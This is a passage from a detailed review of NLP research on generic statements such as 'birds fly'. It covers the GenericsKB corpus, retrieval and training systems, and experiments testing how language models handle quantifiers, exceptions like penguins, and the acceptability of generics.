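The team scored these explanations with a BERT model instead of human judges. They trained it with the pairs of facts behind the QASC questions as good examples and pairs that the search had found for wrong answers as bad ones. This let them score many explanations with little effort, but the good and bad examples also differed in style. One fact in each good pair came from a set of 928 that Khot and colleagues had selected from clean school-science sources, while the bad pairs came from an automatic search of web text.

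The model could therefore have learned to prefer sentences that sound like a textbook, whether or not they support the answer. GenericsKB-Best is full of textbook-like sentences. The vehicle example suggests that some of the improvement is real, but measuring how much would require people to rate a sample of explanations without knowing which corpus each came from.

### Questions without answer choices

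Multiple-choice questions make searching easier because the system can include each possible answer in its query, but people using a search engine don't supply answer choices. In *Differentiable Open-Ended Commonsense Reasoning*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) removed the choices and used GenericsKB-Best as the store of facts. They count 1,025,413 unique facts in it, about 4,500 more than its builders reported, and don't explain the difference. They also say it contains only naturally occurring generics, although a program synthesized about a quarter of it.

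The DrFact system ranks possible answers from a list of 80,524 concepts, which are nouns and short noun phrases that appear in the facts. For the question "what can help alleviate global warming?", it could start with a fact about carbon dioxide and move to "trees remove carbon dioxide from the atmosphere through photosynthesis", which makes "tree" a possible answer.

DrFact moves between facts by combining two kinds of evidence. One is a table of links, which connects two facts if, for example, they share a concept and the second adds at least two new ones. The other is a measure of how well a fact fits the question and the facts found so far, based on vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a sentence. The system multiplies the two:

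new weight of a fact = weight from links × weight from meaning

A fact with weights of 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.3, while a fact with no link would get 0 however relevant it seemed. This helps the system stay on the subject. When asked what will separate iron filings from sand, DrFact went from iron filings to magnetic fields to magnets, while a method that used only the vectors retrieved a sentence about how rough stainless steel is after filing.

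Lin and colleagues tested DrFact on 2,138 questions adapted from ARC, QASC and OpenBookQA, with an average of 7.5 accepted answers each. DrFact had at least one accepted answer in its top 50 for 70.9% of the questions, compared with 66.8% for the vector-only method. Reordering the answers with a slower model raised DrFact's figure to 86.6%, but the top 100 still contained only about half of the accepted answers.

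Moving between facts helped DrFact less than the examples suggest. It still scored 68.1% when the team limited it to a single move. They estimate that about 59% of the questions need only one fact, which would explain the small benefit.

The study also can't show how useful the generics were, because it compares ways of searching one corpus, GenericsKB-Best, and doesn't compare that corpus with another source of knowledge. The same is true of *A Graph-Guided Reasoning Approach for Open-ended Commonsense Question Answering* (2023), which used the same facts and roughly matched DrFact on the ARC questions.

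### Training a model to judge statements

Liu and colleagues used generics to train Vera, the program for judging everyday statements that did better than I2D2's truth filter on most tests. Whatever Vera learned from them is stored in its parameters, and it doesn't search for generics when it runs.

The first stage of training used 775,820 GenericsKB entries, with another 96,977 kept for development. Each entry was grouped with three false versions in which a random subject replaced the original, so "trees produce oxygen" might become "violins produce oxygen". The training groups contained about 3.1 million statements, roughly half of the total for this stage. The rest came from ATOMIC 2020, a collection of knowledge about everyday objects and events.

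One part of the training rewards Vera for scoring the true statement above the other three. If *z* is the score that the model gives a statement, the penalty for a group is:

−log( exp(*z* of the true statement) / sum of exp(*z*) over all four )

The penalty is about 0.34 if the true statement scores 2 and the other three score 0, and about 1.39 if all four score the same. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by learning which subjects go with which properties.

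Liu and colleagues acknowledge that using random subjects makes the task fairly easy, and they warn that some of the "false" statements will be true. For example, if "owls have feathers" becomes "sparrows have feathers", the model is penalized for accepting a true statement.

Replacing subjects at random is especially unlikely to teach a model about exceptions. Few of the subjects in GenericsKB are birds, and fewer still are flightless, so the altered versions of "birds fly" will usually be statements like "spoons fly". The model learns that birds fly and spoons don't, but it sees almost no examples about flightless birds such as penguins.

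It isn't clear how much the generics in GenericsKB contributed to Vera's accuracy. Vera did worse when Liu and colleagues left out the first stage of training, but that stage also included ATOMIC 2020. They had also already removed another part of the training, so they weren't comparing the result with the finished model. Leaving out only GenericsKB would have shown how much it contributed.

By 2023, language models could write supporting facts that earlier systems retrieved from a corpus. In one experiment in Vera, sentences written by GPT-3 raised the accuracy of a smaller question-answering model from 60.5% to 67.4%. Using Vera, whose training data included a collection of generics, to remove implausible sentences raised accuracy further to 70.7%.

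### From birds to penguins

All these systems risk treating a generic as a rule. If a program reads "birds can fly" as a claim about every bird, it can reason like this:

1. Every bird can fly.
2. Every penguin is a bird.
3. Therefore, every penguin can fly.

The logic is valid, but the first line is false, even though the generic is true.

A two-step search can make the same mistake without any formal logic. Suppose a question asks which animal can fly, and one choice is "penguin". The search could find "penguins are birds" and then "birds fly", which shares "birds" with the first sentence and "fly" with the question. This pair fits the pattern that the search looks for, so it seems like a good explanation of a wrong answer. GenericsKB lacks the correction, "penguins don't fly", because its extraction rules exclude negations. A language model given the pair may still reject the answer if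 it learned about penguins elsewhere.

Refusing to draw any conclusion from a generic would avoid the error but make generics nearly useless. Kirkpatrick and Sterken count the same kind of inference as reasonable when it concludes that sparrows fly because sparrows are birds and birds fly. The penguin case differs because the reasoner also has the information that penguins don't fly. Under their "Penguin Principle", a default about a narrower kind overrides a conflicting default about a broader one. Since all penguins are birds, the default about penguins is the narrower one, and the reasoner should conclude that Tweety the penguin doesn't fly.

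Ordinary deductive logic can't work this way because it is monotonic, which means adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A program that has derived "penguins can fly" from universal rules would keep that conclusion after receiving the premise that they can't, and so would contradict itself. Default reasoning lets the program withdraw the first conclusion.

The link between the two kinds can also have exceptions. Kirkpatrick and Sterken give the example of combining "adults are employed" with "college students are adults." Some college students are too young to be adults, and many have no job, so the two generics together are a poor guide to whether college students are employed.

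Listing exceptions wouldn't solve the problem for every generic. Few mosquitoes carry malaria, so a program that applies the generic "Mosquitoes carry malaria" to a particular mosquito will usually be wrong, even if the mosquito belongs to no subtype listed as an exception. For generics like this, the program also needs data on how common the property is.

In 2018, Sedghi and Sabharwal proposed the labels "all", "some" and "none", which deal with part of the problem. A claim about all birds applies to penguins, but a claim about some birds may not. They used these labels and a hierarchy of categories to add facts to a knowledge base before training a model to predict more. This raised the precision of the new facts from 82% to 86.4% without reducing their number. However, the knowledge bases available at the time didn't have the "all" label, and the method also assumes that similar kinds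 have similar properties. That assumption works well for finches and orioles but could mislead a program about penguins, because most of their relatives fly.

The researchers also asked people to check a few well-chosen facts about a kind that the knowledge base barely covered. For orioles, 100 questions chosen by their method led to 483 new facts, while 100 random questions led to none. Asking about the narrower kind directly is a sensible safeguard against overlooking exceptions, since a person who is asked whether penguins fly will say no.

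DrFact and Vera did not use collected exceptions in training. Ralethe and Buys used added knowledge to make models less likely to accept claims such as "all ducks lay eggs". The exemplar sets that Allaway and colleagues built could address this error more directly, since developers could train a model with "penguins can fly" as a false statement instead of "spoons can fly". It's unclear whether anyone has tried this. The 2024 set would be the better choice, because people rejected more than a third of the top-ranked exceptions in the 2023 set.

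### Uses since 2025

The case for searching a corpus of generics is weaker now that language models store so many everyday facts. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that, without searching a corpus, GPT-3.5 answered 74.2% of OpenBookQA's development questions correctly and Vera answered 83.2%. The 2020 BERT system that searched GenericsKB-Best answered 67.8% of the test questions correctly. The questions and training differed, so the gap doesn't measure the value of retrieval, but the scores show that a model could do well without it.

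Liu and colleagues list GenericsKB among the training data for Flan-T5, a 2022 Google model that was the strongest of the existing systems they tested. A researcher who gives such a model sentences from GenericsKB may therefore be giving it text it was trained on.

More recent projects have used the collection mainly as a source of sentences. MGen used it to train a classifier to recognize generics. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning, takes its sentences from GenericsKB because they are more varied than the program-generated sentences in similar tests. One example is the statement that if sound can travel through various kinds of matter, then every soul is "a candidate for immortality".

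JustLogic avoids the problem of exceptions such as penguins because it is based on propositional logic, which treats each sentence as a single unit and ignores the words inside it. When a premise has the form "if one sentence, then another", it doesn't matter whether either sentence is true or has exceptions, so the sentences no longer serve as knowledge about the world.

It is hard to tell how many other projects use the data. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Generics KB* lists no models trained on the collection, but Vera was trained on it, so the list is incomplete. The licence allows anyone to reuse the data, even commercially, if they give credit, and companies may have done so without publishing anything.

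People can inspect and correct a searchable corpus, which is still an advantage over a model's memory. Lin and colleagues argue that answers are less trustworthy when a system can't show the facts behind them. If a program answers that penguins can fly and cites "birds fly", an engineer can see what went wrong and add the missing exception.

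## Testing how models interpret and accept generics

A language model that answers without searching a corpus depends on what it learned about generics in training. Researchers have tested that knowledge by measuring the probability a model assigns to the words of a generic, and by asking the model for a judgment, as a psychologist would ask a person. The results depend heavily on the method.

### Which quantifier fits a generic

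Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues built ConGen, a collection of 2,873 natural sentences in context, to find out how strong a generalization people make when they use a generic. They trained a classifier on GenericsKB and Gen-A-tomic, used it to search over 100 million sentences of web text and a set of Reddit comments, and labelled the best candidates by hand. To reduce the number of candidates, they also dropped sentences that contained a comma or a word from a list that includes "can" and "than". Because of this selection, ConGen's generics aren't a random sample of the generics people write.

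Their measure, p-acceptability, finds the quantifier that makes the end of a sentence easiest for a language model to predict. It compares the bare generic with versions that start with "all", "most" and "some". For each version, the researchers compute the average surprisal of the property tokens, which are the tokens after the verb:

H = −(1/|P|) Σ log p(*tᵢ* | *t₁* … *tᵢ₋₁*)

The sum runs over P, the set of positions of the property tokens. The probability of each token depends on everything before it, including the quantifier. The version with the lowest H is the p-acceptable one.

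In "tigers have stripes", the only property token is "stripes". With invented probabilities, the calculation goes like this:

| Words before "stripes" | Probability of "stripes" | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Tigers have | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| All tigers have | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Most tigers have | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Some tigers have | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The version with "all" has the lowest surprisal, so "all" is the p-acceptable quantifier here. The measure excludes everything up to the verb, so the surprisal of the word "all" itself is not counted.

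Leaving those words out makes a large difference. When Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues averaged surprisal over the whole sentence, Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, assigned the lowest surprisal to the bare form for only 0.7% of ConGen's generics. When they used the property tokens alone, the share rose to 34%, still only modestly above the 25% expected from a random choice among the four versions.

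The model's pattern of errors is more encouraging than its score. For ConGen sentences that people wrote with "some", the model chose "some" most often, sometimes chose "most" and rarely chose "all". Confusing neighbouring quantifiers is reasonable, because a writer could often have used either.

### How many generics are weak

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues then removed the bare form from the options, so that the model had to choose an explicit quantifier for each generic. "All" and "most" each fitted about 40% of ConGen's generics best, and "some" fitted about 18%. They call the last group, which includes "Plastics bind heavy metals", weak generics, meaning that the property probably belongs to only a minority of the kind. With Mixtral 8×22B, the largest model they used, the share of weak generics was 23% among the bare-plural generics in GenericsKB, so they estimate that about one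 generic in five is weak overall.

They also found that most of these weak generics do not describe anything dangerous or striking. This is useful to theorists, who have relied on a few examples about mosquitoes and sharks.

The estimate is rough, and nobody checked how many members of each kind have the property. The published examples that fit "some" include "Modern day birds descend from dinosaurs", which is true of every bird. "Some" can evidently fit best for reasons unrelated to prevalence, such as which phrases are common in web text.

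Abassy and colleagues ran a similar comparison on six other models and found that "some" was the best-fitting quantifier for 19% to 27% of ConGen's generics. They repeated it on 84 generics for which people had estimated prevalence. In five of the six models, the generics that best fitted "all" had the highest average prevalence and those that best fitted "some" had the lowest. P-acceptability therefore seems to track prevalence across a large group of sentences, but it isn't reliable for a single sentence.

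### What context changes

Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also measured p-acceptability with some of the preceding text included. In a shorter version of the paper, they report that the share of generics for which the bare form was the best fit rose from 35% to 50% with the first 20 tokens of context. The equivalent scores for sentences with "all", "most" and "some" changed much less. Text from unrelated documents didn't help, so the improvement comes from what the context is about, not just from having more words.

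They conclude that generics are sensitive to context in a way that quantified sentences are not. This could mean that context affects when people choose a generic over a quantified sentence, or that it affects what the generic means. Rachel Sterken holds the stronger view that context determines how strong a generalization a generic expresses.

The experiment supports the first interpretation better. When the model had to choose among "all", "most" and "some", adding context barely changed how often it chose each one. If context often changed the strength of a generic, it should also have changed which explicit quantifier fit best. But the model's choices for individual sentences could have changed in opposite directions and cancelled out, so this is weak evidence against Sterken's view.

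A preliminary result suggests how context helps. For each sentence that the model got right only with context, the researchers found the shortest passage it needed. For generics, 37% of these passages contained a question, compared with 20% of the contexts of all generics in ConGen. Generics are natural answers to questions, so a question may lead the model to predict a general statement.

### Strong readings of stereotypes

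Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues applied the same measure to their 504 stereotypes about real and invented groups. The most common best fit was "all" for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones. Rewording the stereotypes, for example from "liberals are corrupt" to "people who are liberal are corrupt", changed the most common best fit for negative stereotypes about real groups from "all" to "some".

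A version of Mistral-7B that its developers had trained to follow instructions chose "all" less often than the original model for stereotypes about real groups. For negative claims about invented groups, however, "all" remained common even with the longer wording. The extra training may have reduced bias towards familiar groups without teaching the model to be cautious about groups in general.

These results could also have a less worrying cause. Hostile writers often use phrases such as "all of them are murderers", which would make "murderers" easier to predict after "all" whatever the group. Surprisal can't show whether the model has learned a common phrase or tends to attribute the worst traits to every member of a group. It would be more direct to test whether the model draws conclusions about a particular member of an invented group.

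### Whole sentences and direct questions

In 2024 Collacciani and colleagues found little sign that models use the meaning of quantifiers. They put "no", "few", "some", "most" and "all" in front of each of their 1,837 test sentences and averaged surprisal over the whole sentence. A model that uses the quantifiers' meaning should assign lower surprisal to "no unicycles clean dishes" than to "all unicycles clean dishes". Most of the models tended to assign lower surprisal to sentences with "some", "most" or "all", regardless of the rest of the sentence. Llama 2 assigned roughly the same surprisal to all five versions.

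The measure explains part of this failure. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues also got poor results from the surprisal of whole sentences, but better ones from the surprisal of property tokens with Mistral-7B, which both teams tested. They didn't test "no" or "few", though, which can turn an absurd sentence into a true one. Models may distinguish "some" from "all" fairly well and still handle "no" badly.

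Surprisal may also be the wrong measure to compare with a considered judgment. Collacciani and colleagues point out that people's brain responses while reading are similarly insensitive to the quantifier and depend mostly on whether the words usually go together, even when the reader later judges the quantified sentence correctly.

They therefore also asked two instruction-trained models to choose the most truthful of the five versions. The table gives the share of sentences for which each model chose the quantifier people considered right.

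| Right quantifier | Sentences | Llama 2 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 500 | 27.8% | 69.0% |
| Few | 120 | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Some | 500 | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Most | 217 | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| All | 500 | 0.0% | 15.8% |

Weighted by the number of sentences, Llama 2's accuracy was about 31% and Mistral's about 45%. Always answering "some" would score 27%, so Llama 2 did only slightly better than that.

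Some of the errors are defensible. "Some whales are mammals" is literally true, and a cautious reader asked for a truthful sentence might prefer the weaker claim. But "some unicycles clean dishes" is false, so the same defence doesn't apply to it.

In a final test, Collacciani and colleagues gave the models the generic as a premise ("Birds fly, therefore...") and asked them to choose a quantified conclusion. Both models chose "most" and "all" more often than before, including for sentences that are normally absurd. This resembles what people do when they hear a generic about an invented animal and have no other knowledge of it. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how much a result can depend on the form of the question.

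### The argument that generics contain no quantifier

Linguists who believe in GEN, the silent quantifier, think that "ravens are black" has the same basic structure as "ravens are usually black". Cilleruelo Calderón, Almotahari and colleagues (2026), in *Generics are not quantificational*, use language models to argue against this. They compared thousands of natural generics and quantified sentences by the probabilities that models assign to them. Their argument needs three premises:

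1. Language models recover many known facts about the meaning of quantifiers, so their probabilities are informative about quantification.
2. The same probabilities show that generics behave differently from the matching quantified sentences.
3. If generics contained a silent quantifier, they would behave like those quantified sentences.

Together, these premises imply that generics contain no quantifier. The experiments can support the first two, but the third is a claim about how meaning affects the use of words and is open to several objections.

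"All" and "most" are both quantifiers, yet they also behave differently from each other. If generics differ from every pronounced quantifier, then GEN isn't a silent copy of one of those words, but few of its defenders think it is. Sterken holds that GEN varies in strength with context. In Tessler and Goodman's model, the threshold for generics depends on background knowledge. Both accounts predict that no single quantifier will match all generics, as the earlier split between "all", "most" and "some" also suggests.

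Probabilities also reflect much more than meaning. "Usually" and "generally" mean nearly the same thing, but writers use them in different places and at different frequencies. The gap between generics and quantified sentences would support the conclusion only if it were clearly larger than the gap between near-synonyms like these.

The choice of quantifiers for the comparison also matters, because theorists typically compare GEN to adverbs such as "usually". In the ConGen paper, Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues acknowledged that generics may be closer to sentences with adverbs than to those with "all", "most" or "some". A mismatch with "most" would therefore damage the standard view less than a mismatch with "usually".

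The argument is stronger against the idea that a generic is a vague stand-in for "all", "most" or "some" and that listeners work out which one is meant. *Linguists Who Use Probabilistic Models Love Them* (2020), a paper on a probabilistic theory of meaning, gives a separate reason to doubt this idea. Children and adults find generics easier than precise quantifiers, which would be odd if they had to choose a precise quantifier before they could understand a generic. But the paper still treats generics as quantified sentences, with a vague quantifier that takes less computation than a precise one. Generics could therefore be easy to understand and still contain a silent quantifier, provided it is simple.

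### The human rule and twelve models

Whatever generics mean, people accept some and reject others, and Abassy and colleagues tested whether models do so for the same reasons. Their starting point was the study by Ryu and colleagues (2022), in which people rated 84 generics. Twenty of these put one category inside another, as in "dogs are mammals", and 64 attribute a feature to a kind, as in "ducks lay eggs". For the 64, the regression equation introduced earlier predicts acceptability (A) from prevalence (P) and cue validity (C):

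A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Suppose people think that half of all lions have manes and half are male, so that P is 50 for both. Manes have high cue validity for lions and maleness has low cue validity, so C might be +2 for the first and −2 for the second. The predictions are:

- "Lions have manes": −1.81 + 2.00 + 2.32 − 1.00 = +1.51
- "Lions are male": −1.81 + 2.00 − 2.32 + 1.00 = −1.13

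The equation therefore predicts that people will accept the first and reject the second, as they do. Rounding in the published coefficients could change each prediction by up to about three quarters of a point, which isn't enough to reverse either one.

Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models the same questions on the same scales. Six were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four were larger models that answered directly, and two were reasoning models from 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. The models also rated 732 items that the team made from ConGen's 970 generics. To ask about cue validity, the team had to give each item a broader category for comparison, such as "a toy" for "dolls wear dresses". The right category is often debatable. Two annotators reviewed 557 of the team's choices and agreed on 394, or 71%.

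For the 64 feature sentences, the correlation between a model's acceptability ratings and people's ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Gemma 2, one of the small models, had the highest correlation. The two reasoning models scored 0.68 and 0.58, so newer models' ratings weren't necessarily closer to people's.

The models broadly followed the same rule as people. Both prevalence and cue validity raised acceptability, and cue validity tended to matter most for rare properties. When Abassy and colleagues used people's estimates of prevalence and cue validity, all twelve models showed this interaction in the same direction as people, but the interaction was statistically significant in only two. With the larger ConGen set and estimates averaged across similar models, it was significant in seven. The small number of human-rated sentences probably made the effect harder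 to detect in the first analysis.

Prevalence and cue validity explained 55% of the variance in people's ratings but only 3% to 42% of the variance in models' ratings, depending on the model. Noise accounts for part of this gap, because each human rating is an average over several participants and each model rating is a single whole number.

Prevalence also predicted acceptability less well for natural sentences that put one kind in a broader category. The correlation ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 across models on Ryu and colleagues' 20 category sentences, but from 0.37 to 0.60 on ConGen's 150. The models' prevalence estimates differed much more on ConGen, which includes technical sentences such as "Rabbits are hind gut fermenters". On the half of the items where these estimates agreed most, the correlation was higher for every model.

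### Characteristic, striking and true

Some generics sound wrong even though nearly every member of the kind has the property. "Humans are over three years old" is true of most people but doesn't describe what humans are like. Abassy and colleagues therefore asked the models how characteristic each property was of its kind. They also asked how alarming or noteworthy the property would be, to test Leslie's suggestion that danger affects whether people accept a generic.

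For most of the larger and reasoning models, prevalence and cue validity explained only 3% to 24% of the variance in ratings of the 64 feature sentences. Adding the two new factors raised this to between 33% and 50%, and most of the increase came from how characteristic the property was. That factor also helps explain how models judged "Canadians are right-handed", which the human equation gets wrong. Most of the larger models rejected the sentence, and nearly all the models rated right-handedness as uncharacteristic of Canadians.

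How striking a property was had almost no effect on whether the models accepted a generic, even though all of them identified carrying malaria as more alarming than having a radio. It is less clear that people differ from models here. Abassy and colleagues cite an experiment by Hermans and colleagues (2026) in which danger affected how justifiable people found a generic only when the property was neither very rare nor very common.

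When Abassy and colleagues asked the small models to explain their ratings, a common reason for accepting a sentence was that it was correct, and common reasons for rejecting one were that it was inaccurate or too broad. Based on these explanations, the team asked all twelve models how factually accurate each generic was and whether it claimed more than was warranted. Factual accuracy was the strongest predictor, with the largest weight in almost every model.

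This finding explains less than it seems to, because a close relation between the two sets of ratings is to be expected. "How acceptable is this sentence?" and "how factually accurate is it?" are similar questions, and the models answered both on a scale from −3 to +3. A model's rating of "mosquitoes carry malaria" as accurate also doesn't solve the original puzzle of why the sentence counts as true when hardly any mosquitoes carry malaria.

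However, models rejected up to a quarter of the statements they considered accurate. Their accuracy ratings also depended on how common and how characteristic the property was, so these factors from psychology seem to affect acceptance largely by changing whether models judge a statement true. Without human answers to the accuracy question, nobody can tell whether the same holds for people.

Together, the six factors explained only 10% of the variance in Gemini 3.8 Flash's ratings of ConGen's feature sentences and 20% in Qwen3.8 Flash's, compared with 29% to 68% for the other models. One possible reason is that these two models, the newest tested, accept nearly all the sentences, which would leave little variation to explain.

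Generics about people were a partial exception to the usual pattern. The models accepted that most engineers are male but rejected "Engineers are male" as inaccurate and too broad. People also reject such sentences more than the equation predicts, perhaps because they can think of many counterexamples or want to avoid stereotypes. Training models to avoid offensive answers could have a similar effect. Cilleruelo Calderón and colleagues, by contrast, found strong readings of negative stereotypes using surprisal, which suggests that a model's explicit answers can be more cautious than its word predictions.

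### Changing the models' hidden states

Correlations between ratings can't show what a model uses to reach a judgment. Abassy and colleagues therefore changed the internal calculations of the six small models. As a model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which later layers use to predict what comes next. The experiment had four steps:

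1. The researchers recorded hidden states while a model read questions about each factor, such as prevalence.
2. They used regression to find a direction for each factor, meaning a pattern of changes in the numbers that goes with a higher rating on that factor when the other five stay the same.
3. While the model read the question about acceptability, they moved its hidden state along one of these directions at a single layer.
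4. They measured how much the model's expected rating changed. This is the average of the possible answers weighted by their probabilities, so a model that gives +2 a probability of 0.6 and +3 a probability of 0.4 has an expected rating of 2.4.

They also moved the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. If that had changed the rating just as much, there would have been little reason to think the specific directions for the factors mattered.

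A large push can put a model in a state that no real sentence would produce, so in a second experiment the researchers kept the changes within the range that actually occurs. They gave sentences rated low on a factor the position of sentences rated high, and vice versa. The table shows the lowest and highest effects across the six models, in points on the acceptability scale.

| Factor | Effect of a push | Effect of a swap |
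|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | +0.59 to +2.50 | +0.05 to +1.79 |
| Prevalence | +0.47 to +1.82 | +0.11 to +0.72 |
| Cue validity | +0.30 to +1.81 | +0.04 to +0.58 |
| Characteristic property | +0.18 to +1.52 | 0.00 to +0.40 |
| Claiming too much | −0.11 to −0.88 | 0.00 to −0.58 |
| Striking property | +0.22 to +0.51 | +0.02 to +0.07 |
| Random direction | −0.09 to +0.11 | 0.00 to +0.02 |

Pushing along the direction for claiming too much lowered acceptability in all six models. A higher number on that question means that a sentence goes too far, so the directions seem to carry some of the meaning of the questions rather than just making a model give higher numbers.

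Factual accuracy had the largest effect in nearly every comparison, which fits the ratings. However, Abassy and colleagues compared the factors at the layer where pushing along the accuracy direction had its greatest effect. Other factors might have their greatest effects at other layers, so the table probably overstates factual accuracy's lead. The experiment is good evidence that several factors can influence these models' judgments, but weaker evidence about which matters most. It also included none of the larger models or reasoning models.

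### The missing human ratings

Nobody has collected human acceptability ratings for ConGen's 732 items. For these items, Abassy and colleagues can show that a model combines its own estimates of prevalence and cue validity as the human equation predicts, but not that it accepts the same sentences as people. People might also combine the factors differently for natural generics, since Ryu and colleagues derived the equation from sentences that psychologists had written to differ in specific ways.

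Human ratings would be fairly cheap to collect. With ten answers per item, the acceptability question would take 7,320 judgments, fewer than half of the 20,000 used for GenericsKB's labels. Two sets would be worth collecting, one with the surrounding text and one without. Abassy and colleagues presented every sentence on its own, although ConGen stores the context that can make a sentence such as "Swimmers have long torsos" acceptable.

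## Testing models on exceptions and instantiations

A model can accept "birds can fly" but wrongly treat it as a claim about every bird. Ratings of the generic alone can't reveal this error, but a researcher can test for it with exemplars such as "penguins can't fly". The tests can check whether the model also accepts "all birds can fly", whether it rejects the generic after being shown the exception, and whether it infers that an unfamiliar bird can fly.

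### Accepting "all ducks lay eggs"

People often accept a false universal claim when the matching generic is true, an error psychologists call generic overgeneralization. In experiments by Leslie, Khemlani and Glucksberg (2011), participants accepted "all ducks lay eggs" on about half of trials. Even participants who had just judged that male ducks don't lay eggs accepted it on almost 20% of trials.

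In 2022 Ralethe and Buys tested masked language models, which learn by predicting hidden words, for the same error. They used their animal generics from GenericsKB, which include minority properties such as lions having manes. They concluded that the models overgeneralize from "ducks lay eggs" to "all ducks lay eggs".

That conclusion rests partly on questionable counting. Allaway and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that Ralethe and Buys also treated a model's use of "some" as evidence of overgeneralization, although "some ducks lay eggs" is true. The data could cause a similar problem with "all", because Ralethe and Buys made some of their generics by deleting "all" or "every" from a sentence. If the original sentence was true, a model that puts the word back hasn't made a mistake.

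In their own tests, Allaway and colleagues counted only "all" and "every". They used 10,488 animal generics for which their system had generated default exceptions, meaning members of the kind that lack the property. The first test came in two versions:

1. Without an exception, the model saw a blank followed by "birds can fly" and had to list the five best quantifiers for the blank.
2. With an exception, the model first read that birds can fly but that penguins cannot. It then saw "Therefore", the blank and "birds can fly", and had to list five quantifiers as before.

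The researchers asked for five answers because a model gives nearly the same answer every time, whereas a psychologist can question many people. They ran the second version with up to three exceptions per generic and averaged the results.

All four models (GPT-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2) sometimes listed a universal quantifier. Mentioning an exception made this less common for GPT-3 and GPT-4, as one would hope, but more common for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. Vocabulary may explain part of the difference. GPT-4 suggested 146 phrases that combine "only" with an adjective, such as "only female", while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 each suggested fewer than 50. A model that can produce "only female" for ducks can more easily complete its list without using "all".

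The list format also makes the test too easy to fail, because English has few common quantifiers and a list of five may well include "all" even when the model puts "most" first. Listing "all" fifth is much weaker evidence of overgeneralization than agreeing that all birds can fly.

A second test was closer to the experiments with people. For 1,000 of the generics, Allaway and colleagues asked models separate yes-or-no questions about statements such as "all birds can fly" and "penguins cannot fly". A model that treats penguins as an exception and "all" as allowing no exceptions should answer no to the first and yes to the second. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 gave this pair of answers for about 71% of the generics.

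The researchers also report that not knowing the exception could explain only about 7.5% of the cases in which these two models accepted the universal claim, or about 2% of all the generics. These figures imply that the models accepted the universal claim for roughly 27% of the generics and overgeneralized, accepting the claim despite knowing an exception, for about 25%.

Llama 2 seemed to overgeneralize very little, but it answered correctly for only 26% of the generics. It rejected both statements for 40%, and another 19% of its responses couldn't be read as yes or no. Its low rate of overgeneralization probably reflects trouble with the task rather than a good grasp of "all".

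The 25% is not comparable with the 50% for people. The psychologists were especially interested in properties that about half of a kind has, such as laying eggs, whereas the generated exceptions often concern much smaller groups, such as birds with a broken wing.

### Whether a Yeb has horns

Allaway and colleagues also tested inheritance, which means concluding that a subtype has a property because its parent type does. They used 1,000 animal generics and invented names for the subtypes, so that a model couldn't rely on prior knowledge of them. In the simplest case, they told the model that sheep have horns and that a Yeb is a sheep, then asked whether "a Yeb has horns" logically follows. Other questions added an intermediate step, in which a Yeb is a bighorn sheep and a bighorn sheep is a sheep.

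Half of the questions included an exception, such as that sheep don't have horns if people have removed them for safety. The researchers also asked about the opposite conclusion, "a Yeb does not have horns", and counted "no" as support for inheritance. The table gives the share of answers that supported inheritance.

| Model | "Has horns", no exception | "Has horns", with exception | "Does not have horns", no exception | "Does not have horns", with exception |
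|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 88.5% | 11.6% | 88.9% | 41.7% |
| GPT-3 | 94.4% | 16.4% | 96.9% | 55.4% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 72.7% | 99.9% | 96.4% |

Only the questions with the conclusion "a Yeb has horns" show whether a model treats the generic as a universal rule. A model may reject "a Yeb does not have horns" because it infers that a Yeb has horns, or because it treats neither conclusion as valid.

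When given no exception, all three models usually accepted that a Yeb has horns. This is an error in deductive logic, because "sheep have horns" allows for sheep without horns, but it is correct in default reasoning, since nothing suggests the Yeb is unusual.

The exception shouldn't change the answer under either default or deductive reasoning. The default still applies because nobody has said that the Yeb is one of the sheep without horns, and the deductive conclusion was invalid from the start. Yet GPT-3.5 Turbo's acceptance of the conclusion fell by 77 percentage points. The exception may have led the model not to treat "sheep have horns" as universal, in which case its new answer is more logical. The model may also have treated the exception as a hint about the Yeb, because people usually mention things that are relevant. Allaway and colleagues cite psychological studies in which the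 choice and number of exceptions similarly affected people's conclusions.

The models' ranking therefore depends on whether they are judged on default reasoning or deduction. When the questions included an exception, GPT-4 was the best of the three at default reasoning and the worst at deduction. The models were asked what "logically follows", which favours the deductive standard, but most people would probably say that a Yeb has horns.

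### Keeping a generic after new information

In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), Alina Leidinger, Robert van Rooij and Ekaterina Shutova tested whether models' responses to a generic change when one more sentence is added. They used one dataset drawn from Allaway and colleagues' 2023 exemplar set and another of 260 pairs of abstract statements, such as "birds have property P" and "eagles do not have property P".

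For "birds fly", the model first saw a question about whether the statement is true, followed by the answer "yes". It then read a new sentence and had to answer the question again.

| New sentence | Relation to "birds fly" | Right answer to "Is 'birds fly' true?" |
|---|---|---|
| Penguins don't fly | exception | yes |
| Owls fly | supporting case | yes |
| Hoes can be used to cut grass | irrelevant | yes |

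The correct answer is yes in all three cases because "birds fly" tolerates exceptions and has nothing to do with hoes. The supporting case is the simplest. Someone who accepts "birds fly" would expect an owl to fly, so seeing one fly may strengthen the belief but gives no reason to drop it. A model that switches to "no" after reading about owls must be reacting to something other than the evidence.

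The researchers tested seven open models with three wordings of the question and took the majority answer. They used only generics from the exemplar set that the model had accepted when given them alone, so agreement started at 100%. This left between 1,245 and 2,244 items per model.

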